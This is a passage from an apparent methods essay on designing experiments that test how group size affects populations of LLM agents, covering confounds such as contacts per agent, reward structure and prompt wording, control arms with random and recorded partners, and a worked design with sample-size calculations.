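Another way to save money is to replace live models with stored probabilities, as Flint and colleagues did. If a study used live agents up to N = 50 and stored probabilities from N = 100, a change in behaviour between those sizes could come from the switch in method rather than the added agents. Flint and colleagues avoided this by simulating every size and repeating some with live agents. However, they did only 20 live runs per size with Llama, which leaves a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points either way, so the comparison could miss a sizeable difference between the two methods.

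The two methods also treat invalid answers differently. In the live experiments, Flint and colleagues discarded any answer that broke the required format and asked again, whereas the stored probabilities cover only the two permitted words. This difference would matter if a model broke the format more often when it was about to choose one word than the other. The provider of a commercial model might also update it partway through the experiment. Testing the population sizes in random order, instead of from smallest to largest, keeps such an update from looking like an effect of size.

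### Changes in who is in the group

Some experiments include special agents, such as a committed minority. A test of size should normally keep their share of the group fixed, not their number, but researchers define that share in different ways. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* defines it as the ratio of stubborn agents to regular ones. When 35 stubborn agents joined 50 regular ones, the ratio was 0.7, but the stubborn agents made up 41% of the group.

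Adding stubborn agents this way also increased the group from 50 to 85 and lengthened the list that each regular agent reads from 49 opinions to 84. In the naming-game experiments, committed agents replaced ordinary members, so N stayed the same. Replacement is a better design for comparing minorities, and a researcher can then vary N separately.

Mixing different models in a team raises a similar problem. Hu and colleagues tested teams of identical agents, but also a team that began with one Qwen model and then gained a DeepSeek, a GLM and a Kimi model in turn. Working alone on a set of web-search questions, Qwen had answered 36.0%, DeepSeek 56.2%, GLM 43.5% and Kimi 60.6%. As the team grows from one model to four, the average solo score of its members therefore rises from 36% to 49%, and the best member's rises from 36% to 61%. Both increases would occur even if the agents never communicated.

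Hu and colleagues partly allow for differences between models by comparing each model's accuracy in the team with its accuracy alone. All four models improved, and the weaker ones gained the most. This shows that the team helped its members, but not whether a fifth agent would help because it makes the team larger or because it is a different model. A cleaner test would use groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents, with the four models in equal numbers, and compare them with isolated groups with the same mix of models.

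### Contacts and group size

In a fully connected group, adding agents also gives each agent more contacts, and measurements by Baumann and Starnini suggest how much this could affect behaviour. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once 28% to 34% of those contacts had shared it, depending on the post. The threshold was 18% to 29% with 50 contacts and 8% to 12% with 152.

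Each agent has 20 contacts in a fully connected group of 21, and 152 in a fully connected group of 153. A post could therefore spread much more easily in the larger group because agents respond differently when they have more contacts, but someone who compared only these two groups would attribute the difference to group size. An experiment could separate the two factors by testing groups of 200 and 1,000 agents, each with 10 contacts per agent and again with 50. Comparing groups with the same number of contacts per agent then shows the effect of size, although a post still has further to travel in the larger network.

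### What agents know and what they can win

A prompt may reveal the size of the group, as the length of the list of opinions does in De Marzo and colleagues' prompt. Less obvious clues can also matter. The naming-game prompt, for example, states the current round, so agents in large groups will see higher round numbers if those groups take longer to agree.

If a prompt has to mention the group's size, the experimenter can vary the stated size independently of the real one. For example, the prompt could tell some groups of 10 and some groups of 1,000 that they have 10 members, and tell the other groups of each size that they have 1,000. If the agents' behaviour follows the stated number, the cause is the wording. A simpler test is to tell a lone agent that it belongs to a group of 1,000 and see whether its first answer changes.

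Rewards can also depend on N. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies agents that compete for limited resources, such as slots for charging a device. Ten slots are enough for ten agents, but with 20 agents at least half must wait, however well they coordinate. An experimenter should keep the ten slots to study crowding, but increase them in proportion to the number of agents to study coordination.

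Even when the number of slots grows in proportion to the number of agents, groups of different sizes aren't fully comparable. Suppose there are slots for half of the agents, and each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for one. On average, about 6% of the agents in a group of 10 ask and get nothing, compared with 0.6% in a group of 1,000, because the number of requests varies less, relative to group size, in a large group. A control in which the agents don't interact would show the same improvement.

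A bonus for unanimity has the opposite problem. If each agent independently makes the right choice 95% of the time, four agents earn the bonus in 81% of attempts, 24 agents in 29%, and 200 agents almost never. A large group might stop trying because it has almost no chance of earning the bonus. The naming game avoids this by paying agents for each meeting, with the same payoffs at every N.

### Why something has to vary

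No design can remove all of these differences at once, because some of the quantities are tied together by arithmetic. In a game played in pairs,

N × games per agent = 2 × total pairings

If 24 agents play 30 games each, the run has 360 pairings. With 200 agents, the experimenter can keep 30 games per agent, which requires 3,000 pairings, or keep 360 pairings, which gives each agent an average of 3.6 games. Keeping the same number of games per pair, as discussed for agents that learn, would raise the number of games per agent.

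What to hold constant therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Hold constant | What still changes with N |
|---|---|---|
| Do larger groups agree less easily, given equal experience? | Games per agent | Total games and cost |
| Is a larger team worth its price? | Total cost | Effort per agent |
| Do larger groups differ when every pair knows each other equally well? | Games per pair | Games per agent |
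| Does size matter when every agent sees equally many others? | Contacts per agent | Distance across the network |

Adding agents also changes how much computation is used. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources (reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, independent samples and calls to outside tools) and concludes that a single agent and a team can't match on all of them. Researchers should therefore state which ones they are matching before they see any results, so that they can't pick the comparison that favours their preferred conclusion.

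### Partners that do not respond

Agents in a non-interacting control read nothing from one another, so a real group can differ from it for two reasons. Agents may change their answers after reading almost anything, or they may adjust to one another, with each agent's messages affecting what it later reads. An experimenter can separate these causes by giving agents partners whose messages don't depend on what the agents say.

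The simplest such partner says a random word each time. The agent still sees matches and mismatches, and its memory fills at the normal rate, but nothing it says affects what it hears next. If agents come to prefer M with these partners, they don't need a group to develop that preference. Llama 3.1 agents probably would, judging by their responses to short histories.

In real play, one word becomes steadily more common, a pattern that random words lack. Using recorded partners preserves it. The experimenter saves a finished run, replaces each member with a fresh agent, and gives that agent the words the member's partners said, in their original order. The fresh agents read what the original agents read, but no other agent reads what they say.

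A recording contains the result of the original group's interaction, so if that group settled on M, fresh agents that simply follow their partners will also end on M. They will all agree without ever influencing one another. One solution is to replay each run twice, swapping Q and M throughout the second replay. Agents that only follow will then end on M in one replay and on Q in the other, and the two results cancel out. Any remaining bias towards M or Q comes from how agents respond to them, without help from feedback.

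Debates need the same kind of control. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all agents start from the same evidence, their messages can't add information about the right answer. The agents may still do better after reading one another's messages, but only because they have done more computation, and irrelevant messages might prompt that extra computation too. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this possibility in the experiment described earlier, using answers to unrelated questions.

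Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar placebo on Hidden Profile, a task that divides the evidence among the agents so that they have something to tell one another. Debate scored lower than a placebo with mismatched content, and lower than guessing among the four options. It scored higher than pooled answers that used less computation, but that alone doesn't show that the agents combined their evidence.

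### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether interaction makes agents favour one of two words, A or B, and whether the effect grows with group size. The sizes could be 1, 2, 8, 32 and 128. After 2, each size is four times the previous one, which halves the chance variation in the average answer. A single agent has no partner, so N = 1 serves only as a baseline for the larger sizes.

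All agents run on the same version of the same model, with a prompt that doesn't mention the group. The program pairs the agents at random in each round until each has played 30 games. Every run then ends, whether or not the group agrees, so that slow runs count as much as fast ones. The group's choice is the most common word in the agents' last games, with a coin toss to settle ties. The researcher records unanimity separately and continues some runs at N = 128 for 300 games to check that 30 were enough.

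Three control arms accompany the live groups:

| Arm | What each agent hears | What a difference from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Nothing; it gives one word with an empty memory | – |
| Random partners | Words chosen by coin toss | A reaction to having any partner |
| Recorded partners | Words from a finished live run, replayed as they were and with A and B swapped | A reaction to realistic streaks |
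| Live group | Words from agents that hear it too | Mutual adjustment |

Agents in the first two arms never affect one another, so the researcher can store a few thousand individual histories and draw groups of any size from them. The recorded arm takes about twice as much computation as the live one because each live run needs two replays. Adding a condition with 32 agents, each with only seven fixed partners, would help show whether any difference between N = 8 and N = 32 comes from meeting the same partners less often.

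The random-partner arm runs first and shows which word agents lean toward, and the researcher calls that word A. Suppose isolated agents say A 52% of the time. The majority formula then predicts how often isolated groups will choose A:

| N | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated groups choosing A | 52% | 52% | 54% | 59% | 67% |

Before any live run, the researcher picks N = 32 as the deciding size and writes down a prediction, such as that live groups will choose A at least 10 points more often than isolated ones, which here means in at least 69% of runs. Fixing one size in advance prevents a lucky result at another size from counting as confirmation. The baseline has to be precise too. With 10,000 isolated answers, the 67% predicted for N = 128 would have a margin of error of about 8 points, and 40,000 answers would halve it.

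The number of live runs follows from the smallest effect worth detecting. If p₀ is the rate without the effect and p₁ the rate with it, a test at the usual 5% significance level detects the effect 80% of the time with about

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

runs. Telling 0.6 from 0.5 takes 194 runs, and telling 0.69 from 0.59 takes slightly fewer, so 194 runs per size would be enough for the main test. Halving the effect to 5 points would raise the number to 783. These figures treat the baseline as known. If the researcher had to estimate both rates from separate runs, telling 0.6 from 0.5 would take about 388 runs in each arm.

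With 40 runs, a measured share near one half has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and the test would detect a true rate of 60% only about one time in five.

The full set of live runs takes just under a million model calls, three-quarters of them at N = 128. If that is too expensive, the researcher could leave out the largest size and still have a good test at N = 32. Cutting the number of runs to 40 at every size would save about as much, but the experiment would usually miss the effect it was designed to find.
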